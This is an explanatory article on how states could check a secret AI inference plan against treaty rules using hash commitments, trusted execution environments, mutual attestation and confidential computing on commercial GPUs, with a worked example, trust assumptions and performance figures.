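# Checking a secret AI inference plan against agreed rules on hardware both sides trust

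## What an inference plan is and why it must be checked in secret

An inference plan declares which AI model someone intends to run, on which machines, for which users and subjects, and within what limits. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests from people or programs. Some researchers on AI and arms control have proposed that states declare such plans and test them against agreed rules before running the models. The hardest requirement is that the test must also keep the plan secret.

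Suppose a defence ministry runs a language model for its intelligence analysts and logistics staff. Its government has signed a treaty under which no state may use AI to help design biological weapons, and no single user may use more than a set amount of computing power. The ministry complies, but the country's main rival has no reason to trust this and asks for proof. The ministry could quickly settle the question by handing over its inference plan, but the rival would then know which model the ministry uses, roughly how much hardware it owns and what its analysts work on. The ministry needs a way to show that the plan obeys the treaty while keeping the plan secret.

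The literature calls the ministry the Prover, which owns the secret plan and must show that the plan obeys the rules. The rival is the Verifier, which must be convinced. Under many treaties, each state would have to play both roles. The test is called the plan check. A checking program whose code both parties have approved reads the plan on a machine they both trust. Only a verdict leaves the machine, ideally a single bit indicating whether the plan complies. No state has announced such a system, and large parts of the proposal have not been built.

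### What the plan contains

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) defines an inference plan as all the information needed to deploy a given model so that its inferences are replicable. This means that someone with the plan and the same request could run the model again and get the same answer. A plan may include some or all of the following parts, each of which lets a Verifier test a different kind of rule.

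| Part of the plan | What it fixes | A rule it helps to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model fingerprint, or the full model | Which model answers the requests | Only models that passed the rules on training may run |
| Hardware identifiers | The type and identity of the chips, perhaps also the network equipment and enclosures | The model runs only on declared machines |
| Permitted subjects | What the model may and may not help with | No help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
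| Limits on computation, tokens and memory | How much work the model may do on a request | No user gets more than a set amount of computation |
| Rules by class of user | Who may ask for what | Only named users may make sensitive requests |

Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and it identifies the model without revealing it. The simplest kind of fingerprint can show that two models are identical but not that they are similar. If the ministry changes one weight among billions, the fingerprint changes completely, though the model may behave exactly as before. A ministry that adjusts its model weekly would therefore have to declare a new fingerprint each week.

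The rules by class of user are important because the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who makes it. A list of forbidden subjects cannot separate a company's own security tester from a thief when both ask for the weak points in a piece of software. Harack and colleagues therefore expect providers to write different plans for different classes of user and to tell the users apart by ordinary login systems.

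A plan also has to be precise enough for a program to compare it with a rule, and later with what the machines did. "Every request and every answer passes through filter F, and no answer uses more than N tokens" is precise enough, while a promise that "the model will not help with weapons" is not. Confirming that the plan contains the required ban is trivial, but examining the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the code that runs the model is much harder.

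A plan can be useful even if the ministry doesn't declare everything. A model fingerprint and a list of machines would be enough for a treaty that lets states run only models that have already passed the rules on training. The rival would gain no assurance about users or subjects, but the ministry would put far less information at risk. Harack and colleagues make a similar argument about training plans, which declare the data, algorithms and settings a developer will use to build a model. They argue that a deal is more likely when the declared information is less sensitive. If that is right, the first inference plans that states agree to check may declare fairly little.

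### What the model did, and how anyone would know

A plan is a statement of intent, while an inference transcript is the record of an actual inference. In its smallest form, the transcript holds the model's fingerprint, the input and output tokens, and metadata. The ministry could have a plan that follows the rules and run something else, and it could also forge a transcript that appears to follow them. A proof of inference addresses the forgery by providing evidence that this model produced this output from this input. With the plan, the transcript and enough computing power, a Verifier could in principle rerun the inference and compare the results. A signature from the chip that ran the inference is quicker but less robust, while a mathematical proof is slower but more robust. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that only the signature was fast enough for use at scale.

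A plan shows only what someone intends to do, while a transcript shows what happened, but checking plans has two advantages. First, a plan can be checked before anything runs. This matters because a model may need only a few exchanges to help someone towards a biological or cyber weapon, so a violation found a month later may be found too late. Second, plans are less sensitive than transcripts, which contain the analysts' actual questions. However, a Verifier who checks only the plan still needs some way to tie it to what later runs.

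A plan check also doesn't cover machines that nobody has declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into showing that declared uses of large-scale computing comply and showing that there are no undeclared uses. A plan check helps only with the first. A compliant plan for one data centre is no evidence about a second, hidden one, and to find undeclared sites a state would still need intelligence services, chip inventories or informants. Weapons that carry their own AI are a separate problem, and Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about them than about data centres.

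### What each side has to hide

The Prover has clear reasons to keep its plan secret. The hardware identifiers in the ministry's plan amount to an inventory of its computing power. A rival could learn roughly how the ministry is organised from the user classes, and infer something about its operations from the permitted subjects. The chips' locations are especially sensitive, because a military that considers its chips a strength will not want a rival to know where they all are. An honest declaration could also reveal that a state is less powerful than it has claimed.

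The Verifier may also need to hide its tests, as Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification*, an essay for the website Lawfare. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain knowledge of biological weapons. A Prover who has seen the test can also prepare for it. If the rival's test were a list of two hundred requests that the ministry's filter must block, a ministry that had seen the list could block only those requests. Harack and colleagues therefore want the machinery of verification built in the open, where anyone can look for flaws, but at least some of the test content kept private. The Prover then has reason to fear that a secret test is a disguised attempt to extract the plan.

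The underlying problem is what the field calls the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal something to show that it complies, and what it reveals may help an enemy. The problem is much older than AI. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus that kept him in power, and that foreign governments would use the knowledge against him. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective inspectors would have to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

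How much a state loses by openness depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond the answer it was meant to give, and what the Verifier's spies already know. Military inference looks bad on all three. The information is about as sensitive as any a state holds, and an ordinary inspection would reveal far more than compliance. Spies and satellites can count missile silos and find large data centres, but they do not reliably show what computations run inside a building, so the Prover cannot assume the Verifier already knows. Designers cannot change how sensitive the information is or what spies know, but they can reduce what a check reveals beyond compliance. A check that revealed only compliance might involve no tradeoff at all.

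This is why the proposals use a program where older treaties used a human inspector. Harack observes that engineers can write code that stores and transmits nothing beyond what the job requires, and that both sides can inspect that code byte by byte. No one can inspect a person this way, and an inspector will go home remembering what they saw. The argument is good but limited, because the ministry must now trust that the machine is running the code both sides read, instead of trusting the inspector's discretion.

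### The technical terms

Most of the tools for building that trust come from ordinary computer security, and a handful of them recur in every design.

A hash function turns any piece of data, however long, into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string or find a second piece of data that produces it. A commitment uses a hash to fix a piece of data without revealing it. The ministry takes its plan P, picks a long random number r, and publishes

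c = H(r, P)

where H is the hash function. It can later present r and P to a machine that recomputes the hash, and if the result equals c, the plan is the one to which the ministry committed. The random number is there to stop guessing. Without it, a rival who suspected that the plan was one of ten thousand likely ones could hash all ten thousand and look for a match.

An encryption key is a string that locks or unlocks data. In public-key encryption, each machine has a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. Key pairs can also be used for digital signatures, which the holder makes with the private key and anyone can check with the public key.

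A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator and all other software on the machine. In principle, the computer's owner cannot read what happens inside. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check that the TEE is real and what code it holds. The chip hashes the code and settings it has loaded, then signs this hash, called the measurement, with a private key built into the hardware. The remote party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the code it approved. In mutual attestation, both parties do this before either sends the machine a secret. Confidential computing means using TEEs and attestation to compute on data that the machine's operator cannot read.

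All of this depends on the built-in key staying secret. If the ministry could extract the key from the chip, it could sign a false measurement for any code it liked, and the rival would see a valid signature. A key or component that must be trustworthy for every later guarantee to hold is called a root of trust. Even without the key, a thief may be able to use side channels to get data that the TEE was supposed to protect. Side channels are unintended paths by which secrets leave a machine, such as timing and power use. Partly for this reason, some designs call for jointly inspected hardware, usually called "mutually verified" in the literature, which both parties have examined and keep under watch.

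A zero-knowledge proof instead shows mathematically that a statement about secret data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. For instance, the ministry could prove that the plan behind commitment c sets a token limit below the treaty's ceiling. The ministry would compute the proof on its own machines, and the rival would check it on its own machines, without learning the limit or having to trust the ministry's hardware.

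### No treaty requires this yet

As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement between states requires anyone to submit an inference plan for checking, in secret or otherwise. Existing agreements are mostly statements of principle and arrangements to talk.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, both countries declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 of the more than 80 countries present endorsed, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting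 AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). By mid-November the channel was still not working, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported, though the two sides planned to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

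The closest thing to the ministry's treaty came later that month in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if the agreement were written down, a plan check could verify only part of it. An inference plan can limit what a model does and for whom, but it cannot show whether a commander thought about the model's answer before acting on it.

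Companies have gone a little further than states. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a December 2026 White House statement that leading American firms will adopt minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The firms have also promised to hire external auditors by the end of December. But companies choose these auditors and give them access, which is very different from having a plan checked by a rival state that must never see it.

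Experts disagree on whether the technology could support a treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) reported widely varying estimates for hardware-based verification between states. The most optimistic was that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it is impossible. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but add that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

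Proposals differ on what hardware a plan check should rely on. One view is that the confidential computing already in commercial AI chips is enough, at least at first. Another is that rival states will need a neutral facility whose hardware both have inspected and keep under guard. Some designs try to avoid relying on any single processor that both sides must trust. The most mathematical approach relies on zero-knowledge proofs, so that the Verifier need trust only its own hardware.

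## How a hidden plan is checked, step by step

In the simplest version of a plan check, both parties trust one machine that has a trusted execution environment (TEE). Baker and colleagues describe three core steps: the parties send the machine encrypted data that only one agreed program can open, the hardware runs that program without leaking anything, and a digital signature confirms that the result came from that program. A full check needs a few more steps, because each party has to rule out particular tricks by the other.

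The closest working examples test AI models rather than inference plans. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which a model's owner and an auditor each keep their material secret from the other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with the same two-way secrecy, using a commercial Google model and unpublished test questions. Most of their steps also apply to checking an inference plan.

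### An invented plan and four rules

Suppose the defence ministry writes a plan with five fields, of the kinds Harack and colleagues list. The treaty comes with two public lists. One gives the fingerprints of 40 models that passed the rules on training. The other gives the numbers, but not the locations, of 50 data halls that the ministry's country has declared.

| Field | The ministry's plan | Treaty rule |
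| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Model 17 | Rule 1: the model is one of the 40 approved models |
| Site | Hall 31 | Rule 2: the hall is one of the 50 declared halls |
| Banned subjects | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Rule 3: the bans include all four |
| User classes | Intelligence analysts, logistics staff | None |
| Daily limit per user | 3 million tokens | Rule 4: the limit is at most 5 million tokens |

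The rival knows the rules and both lists, but not which model the ministry chose, where it will run, who will use it or how much they may use it. No rule applies to the user classes, but the ministry includes them because the machines that later run the plan will use them to determine whom to serve.

### Agreeing on the program

The parties first turn the rules into code. For this plan, the core of the checking program is four comparisons that a programmer could write in an afternoon. Reviewing the program takes longer. Programmers from both countries look for incorrect comparisons and for anything that could leak the plan, such as a network connection or an error message that quotes a field. The ministry can also supply a plan with made-up values so that the rival can try the program before any secrets are at risk. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes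 a 2024 trial in which the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute prepared a test this way, using mock versions of the model and the data.

The machine runs a compiled version of the program, so reading the source code isn't enough. The parties also need reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. Each party uses its own computers to compile the program and the operating system it will run on, then hashes the result. If both do this honestly, they get the same hash, which is the approved measurement M. Trask and colleagues point out that without reproducible builds, a party can tell that the machine is running some fixed software but not which software.

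The parties also have to commit to the rules and the two lists, for instance by hashing them into a second string, R. Otherwise someone could leave the program unchanged but give it a list with an extra model.

### Committing to the plan

The ministry now commits to its plan by sending the rival

C = H(r, P)

where P is the plan in an agreed format, r is a random string of 256 bits and H is the hash function. The fixed length of r closes a small loophole. If r could be any length, the ministry might later claim that the first few characters of the plan had really been the end of r.

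The random string is there to stop guessing, which would be easy with this plan. The rival already knows the 40 models and the 50 halls. Suppose it can also think of 10 likely lists of bans, 20 likely sets of user classes and 100 round numbers for the daily limit. That makes

40 × 50 × 10 × 20 × 100 = 40 million

possible plans, and a laptop could hash them all in about a minute. With r in the hash, the rival would have to try every plan with every possible r, and there are about 10^77 of those.

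The ministry has to choose a new r each time. If it reused r for an unchanged plan, C would be the same, and the rival would learn that the plan hadn't changed. The ministry also has to keep r secret after the check, because the rival still has C, and anyone who obtained r could go back to guessing among 40 million plans.

### Checking the machine

Someone then starts the machine. In the procedure Trask and colleagues used, either party can do this, and the only special power it gains is the ability to switch the machine off. The TEE loads the checking program and creates a new key pair, whose private key never leaves the TEE. Each party sends the machine a freshly chosen random number, called a nonce. The chip replies with a signed report containing the measurement of the loaded software, the two nonces and the new public key.

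For mutual attestation, each party checks this report on its own computers, so neither has to take the other's word for the result. There are three things to check:

- The signature leads back to a certificate from the chip's maker, so the report comes from a genuine chip.
- The party's own nonce is in the report, so the chip signed it just now.
- The measurement equals M, so the machine has loaded the approved software.

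The nonce defends against replay, in which an attacker presents an old message as a new one. Without nonces, a thief who obtained the private key from a March session could present that session's report again in June. The ministry would then encrypt its plan with the matching public key, and the thief could decrypt it. Schnabl and colleagues leave replay prevention out of their published protocol but say that a real system would need it.

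The public key has to be in the signed report for a similar reason. Otherwise the rival could put its own computer between the ministry and the machine, pass on the genuine report and attach its own public key. The ministry would find the report valid and send its plan to the rival.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that a report that passes such checks is evidence that the machine was in the approved state at launch. The report doesn't cover what happens afterwards. If the approved software allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report. The software therefore has to be free of such openings, and each party has to look for them before it approves M.

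### Releasing the keys

Before the check, the ministry encrypts r and P with a key k. It can send the encrypted file ahead of time because nobody can read it without k. Once the report has passed all three tests, the ministry encrypts k with the machine's new public key and sends that too. Only the TEE has the matching private key. If the report fails any test, the ministry keeps k, and its plan stays secret.

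A rival with secret tests would release its own key in the same way. The four rules need no secret tests, but the rival still has a reason to check the report, because it wants to know which program will produce the verdict. The ministry checks the report to find out where its plan is going.

### The verdict and the deletion

The program decrypts the file, computes H(r, P) and compares the result with C. If they differ, the program rejects the plan. If they match, it makes the four comparisons. The chip then signs a statement that contains the verdict, C, M, R and both nonces.

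Each item in the statement prevents a specific fraud. Without C, the ministry could attach the verdict to a different plan. Without M, the verdict could have come from a more lenient program, and without R, it could have been based on last year's rules. The nonces show that the verdict belongs to today's check. Schnabl and colleagues similarly sign their results together with hashes of the model, test code and test data, and publish them in a public log.

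Both parties should receive the verdict at the same moment. If the ministry received it first, it could discard a failure and try again with another plan. Whoever hosts the machine could also shut it down just before it gives a verdict, so the rival should treat a missing verdict as neither a pass nor a failure, and count how often this happens.

The machine then deletes r, P and its keys and shuts down. Both parties have already read the code that does this, because it is part of the approved software. As a second safeguard, the chip encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that it makes at startup and destroys at shutdown, so a copy of the encrypted memory is useless afterwards. The ministry keeps its own copies of r and P, which it will need if it later has to show that the plan it is running is the one used to compute C.

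The table shows how little the rival learns along the way.

| Step | The ministry | The rival | The machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agree on rules and program | Knows the plan, M and R | Knows M and R | Holds nothing |
| 2. Commit | Also knows r and C | Also knows C | Holds nothing |
| 3. Check the machine | Knows that the machine loaded M | Knows that the machine loaded M | Holds the program and a new private key |
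| 4. Release the keys | Learns nothing new | Learns nothing new | Also holds r and the plan |
| 5. Run the program | Learns nothing new | Learns nothing new | Also holds the verdict |
| 6. Sign and send the verdict | Knows the verdict | Knows the verdict on the plan behind C | Holds the same as before |
| 7. Delete | Keeps r, the plan and the verdict | Keeps C and the verdict | Holds nothing |

### A plan that passes and a plan that fails

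The ministry's plan passes because Model 17 and Hall 31 are on the lists, the bans include all four kinds of weapon, and the daily limit of 3 million tokens is below the maximum of 5 million. The rival learns that the daily limit is at or below 5 million tokens and that the four bans are in place. It learns nothing new about the model, the hall or the users.

Now suppose the ministry wants to give each user 8 million tokens a day. It writes a new plan, picks a new r and sends a new C. The program finds that rules 1, 2 and 3 hold and that rule 4 doesn't, and the verdict is "not compliant". The rival learns that the plan breaks at least one rule but not which one. (Even single-bit verdicts can add up to a leak if there are enough of them.)

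An honest ministry would rarely submit a plan that fails, because it has the program, the rules and the lists, so it can run the whole check itself and correct the plan first. A failure would usually mean that someone had made a mistake, since a dishonest ministry would try something other than submitting a plan that fails.

The ministry could commit to the plan with 8 million tokens and then send the machine the plan with 3 million, but the program would reject it because the hash wouldn't match C. The ministry could change the program to raise the ceiling to 10 million, but this would change the program's measurement, and the rival would reject the verdict. Or it could submit the plan with 3 million tokens, pass honestly, and then let its analysts use 8 million anyway. The plan check doesn't prevent this. The commitment only gives a later check something to compare the ministry's machines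 with.

### Light checks and heavy checks

All four rules need only light checks, in which the program reads the plan. A heavy check runs the model or tests how it behaves under its system prompt. The difference matters most for rule 3, because a light check can confirm that the plan bans help with biological weapons but can't show whether the ban works. To find that out, a rival would need the ministry's model to be tested on actual requests.

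Suppose the rival has 200 secret requests for help with biological weapons, and the treaty requires the model to refuse at least 190. The machine now has to hold the model, the system prompt and the requests, generate 200 answers and identify the refusals. The ministry can't run this check in advance, because it doesn't have the requests. It should commit to its plan before the check starts, so that it can't adjust the plan if any requests leak.

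The ministry now has to let hidden material from its rival run next to its own model. Baker and colleagues suggest two protections. The program can restrict the output to a pass or a fail, which leaves very little room to smuggle anything out, and it can let the tests query the model without reading its weights. The ministry may also want to hide some of its own code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code if the machine can confirm that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data anywhere.

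Heavy checks take far more computing. Schnabl and colleagues ran a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, inside a TEE on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without a TEE. If each of the 200 answers were 300 tokens long, the check would take about nine hours at the lower speed and five minutes at the higher one. Either run would cost little at the prices they report, about $3.50 in the TEE and 7 cents on the GPU, but a leading model is many times larger.

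They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed version got 51.4 per cent of questions right on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version on the GPU. Compression also changes the fingerprint, so the compressed model no longer matches the one in the plan. Their solution is to have a TEE compress the model and sign a statement linking the two fingerprints. This proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it would refuse the same requests.

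GPUs with built-in TEEs remove most of the delay. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on such a chip. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for approving and running the tests, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the testers couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

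This is the closest test so far to a heavy check with real secrets on both sides, but it fell short of the full protocol in ways that would matter between rivals. Trask and colleagues report that rewriting Google's code to use only approved operations was too much work, so some of it ran without anyone outside Google inspecting it. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The testers knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept a machine that the ministry had certified itself.

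A light check needs almost no computing. The plan and both lists would fit in a few kilobytes. The program hashes the plan once and compares some strings and numbers. The most demanding part is the public-key encryption, which the chip in a bank card can do. The check could therefore run on a slow, simple chip of an old design.

Nobody knows how to fully inspect a modern chip, which has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, without destroying it. Taking one apart doesn't verify the others, because there is no known way to prove that two such chips are identical. Engineers can, however, photograph the circuits of a much older, single-layer chip and compare them with the design. But a chip this simple will probably lack the memory encryption and attestation of a modern one, so the parties would have to guard it or design those features themselves.

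Preparing and approving a check may take longer than running it. The 2024 trial with Anthropic, which used a small public model and five rows of public data, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The participants spent all but 71 seconds of that writing, reviewing and approving the test. For plan checks, the parties could approve one program and use it for hundreds of plans. Heavy checks would need new tests more often, in case the old ones had leaked.

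### What both sides have to trust

The protocol replaces trust in the other party with trust in several other things. If any of them fails, the ministry may lose its secret, the rival may get a false verdict, or both.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false |
| --- | --- |
| The keys inside the chips, and the maker's own signing keys, are secret | A thief can make an ordinary computer look like the approved machine, then read the plan or invent a verdict |
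| The TEE keeps out whoever has the machine | That party can read the plan, and perhaps change the verdict |
| The chip has no hidden flaw or backdoor | Whoever knows about it can do the same, and the attestation report will still look perfect |
| The measured software matches the source code that both sides read | The machine may run code that nobody approved |
| The checking program has no serious mistakes | The plan leaks, or a plan that breaks the rules passes |
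| The hash function and the encryption are sound | The ministry can swap plans, or the rival can decrypt one |
| r is random and stays secret | The rival can guess the plan from C |
| Each party's own computers are secure | A hacked computer at the ministry releases k to the wrong machine, or one on the rival's side accepts a false verdict |
| The machine really deletes its keys | Someone who recorded the encrypted messages can read the plan later |
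| The rules and lists are right | The verdict is accurate but useless, for instance because model 17 should never have been approved |
| The ministry runs the plan it submitted | The verdict is about a plan that nobody uses |

The parties can test some of these assumptions themselves by reviewing the program, compiling it independently and using widely used cryptography. The assumptions about the chip are harder to test. Trask and colleagues argue that a TEE is safe unless the machine's operator and the chip's maker work together against the user. That is reassuring for two companies that rent a machine from a third, but less so for two states if the chip's maker is based in one of them, since that state's government may be able to force the maker to cooperate.

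The lowest layers of a chip's software are also closed-source, so nobody outside the company can compile and compare them. Trask and colleagues reply that every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard for an operator to use those layers against one particular victim. This helps against a dishonest operator, but not when a state distrusts the manufacturer.

A state could also attack the chip before it reaches the machine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single method is enough against a highly capable attacker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that TEEs are not secure by design against someone with physical access. The parties therefore have to judge the machine's location separately from its attestation report, because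 a machine on a laboratory bench with probes attached could still produce a genuine report.

The machine's location also determines which side is at greater risk, because the ministry could more easily forge a verdict if the machine is in its own building, while the rival could more easily read the plan if it hosts the machine.

Using several machines from different manufacturers only partly solves this. The rival could insist that they all give the same verdict, so the ministry would have to break every one to cheat. But every machine would hold the plan, and as Schnabl and colleagues point out, a single broken TEE is enough to leak it, so each extra machine makes a leak more likely.

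## The case for confidential computing in commercial chips

The quickest way to get hardware for a plan check is to buy or rent what companies already sell. Intel and AMD build trusted execution environments (TEEs) into their server processors, and NVIDIA builds them into its leading AI chips. Supporters argue that these products already have the features a plan check needs, run at close to normal speed, and could be in use years before anyone finished designing special hardware.

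Commercial demand is a large part of the argument. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already use TEEs to keep customers' AI requests private. The customer's device checks the server's attestation before sending anything, much as a treaty inspector would. These companies also have a financial reason to solve problems that a treaty would face, such as fitting large models into TEEs. States could then write a checklist for existing products, which would be much faster than waiting for new chip features. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a meter that counts a chip's computations, and then another 4 years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres.

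The ministry's four light checks could run on a processor alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential computing. The two states could therefore rent a suitable machine today. They would need GPUs with TEEs for heavy checks and, later, to attest the machines that run the plan.

### How a processor and a GPU attest together

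In a heavy check, the processor runs the checking program and the GPU runs the model, so the parties need evidence about both chips. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The checking program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system.

1. The processor measures the virtual machine's software as it starts.
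2. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a report. The GPU measures its own firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and signs the result. The signature depends on a private key that NVIDIA fused into the GPU in the factory.
3. Someone checks the GPU's report. A chain of certificates, each vouching for the next, links the GPU's key to NVIDIA. The firmware measurement has to match one on NVIDIA's list of known-good values.
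4. The virtual machine adds the GPU's evidence to its own measurements. A separate Intel enclave then signs everything with a key that leads back to Intel, so a single report covers both chips.
5. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys and encrypt everything that passes between them.

The last step is necessary because the two chips exchange data over a connection that the machine's operator controls. Without encryption, the operator could copy the model's weights on their way to the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that data inside the GPU's memory is unencrypted, but that access controls keep the rest of the machine out.

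| Link in the chain | What it establishes | Whom the parties must trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor's certificate and report | A genuine TEE started the approved software | Intel or AMD, to build the TEE correctly and guard the signing keys |
| GPU's certificate and report | The GPU is genuine and in confidential mode | NVIDIA, for the same reasons |
| List of known-good firmware | The GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA released | NVIDIA, to release firmware without backdoors |
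| Encrypted connection between the chips | The operator can't read or alter the data in transit | Both chip makers, and the approved software that sets up the connection |
| Connections between GPUs | The GPUs can work on one model together | NVIDIA, and to some extent whoever operates the machine |

The operator appears only in the last row, which is the main attraction of the design because the operator could be the ministry or its rival. The design assumes that the TEEs can withstand attacks by someone with physical access, which a state would have. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service, also run by NVIDIA, that checks the combined evidence. A state that relied on this service would be trusting NVIDIA both to make the chip and to confirm that it is genuine.

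### From one GPU to many

The largest models have up to a few trillion weights and don't fit on one GPU. Sources disagree about whether confidential computing works across several GPUs, mostly because the answer changed between 2025 and 2026.

NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, has limited support for confidential computing across multiple GPUs. NVIDIA announced a mode called Protected PCIe, which puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one confidential virtual machine. It doesn't encrypt the connections between the GPUs, according to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* It relies instead on giving the whole group of GPUs to a single user.

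The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption hardware for these connections, but the software came later. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed the Blackwell B200 for single-GPU use only. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a newer product list it for both single and multiple GPUs, and the company says up to eight B200s or B300s can now work together with encrypted connections. Papers that report no multi-GPU support are therefore out of date on this point, at least for a single server.

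Eight GPUs have enough memory for many models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, or about 1,460 gigabytes for eight. At one byte per weight, that would hold a model of up to about 1.4 trillion weights, minus the space needed for its working data. A larger model would have to be compressed or split across several servers, and Asad and Grunseid expect splitting to be harder in confidential mode.

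NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a whole rack of its newest generation, Rubin, at close to normal speed. The rack has 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, in total about 14 times as much as eight B200s. NVIDIA planned to ship it in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026).

Attestation doesn't yet cover all of a multi-GPU machine. Yin and Wang found that a user of eight connected B300s can check the processor, the GPUs and the general health of the connections. The user can't yet get signed evidence of which software manages the switches or how it routes data, and the machine's operator controls both. Encryption should stop the operator from reading the data, but two rival states would probably want this gap closed before they approved the machine.

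### How much speed it costs

Three companies with a stake in the technology have measured Blackwell chips with confidential mode on and off. Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid) tested B200s, while Phala (Yin and Wang) and NVIDIA tested B300s.

| Test | Task | Loss of throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on four B200s, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on eight B200s, well configured | About 3% |
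| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on one B200, standard software | About 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | Inference on B300s, 397-billion-weight model | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | Inference on B300s, various models and settings | 13–27% |

The results differ mainly because of software. Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang measured 99.8 per cent of normal speed for multiplying large matrices, the main operation in a language model. The delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Their test program sent about 181 instructions for each step of generating text. Confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the program sent the instructions one at a time, but only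 4 per cent longer when it recorded them in advance and sent them as a single bundle.

Yin and Wang likewise recovered much of the lost speed. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, is designed to copy data while it prepares the next step. This normally saves time but wastes it in confidential mode, and turning the feature off removed 57 per cent of the slowdown in one test. A better loading method cut the loading time for a 120-billion-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Most of their headline figures come from single runs, so they are good evidence that the effects are large but weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

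A plan check could tolerate even the worst of these inference slowdowns. At a 39 per cent loss of throughput, a set of 200 answers that normally takes a GPU five minutes would take about eight. The slowdown matters much more if a treaty requires the ministry to run all its approved models in confidential mode. To match 10,000 ordinary GPUs, the ministry would need about 10,300 at a 3 per cent loss and about 13,700 at a 27 per cent loss.

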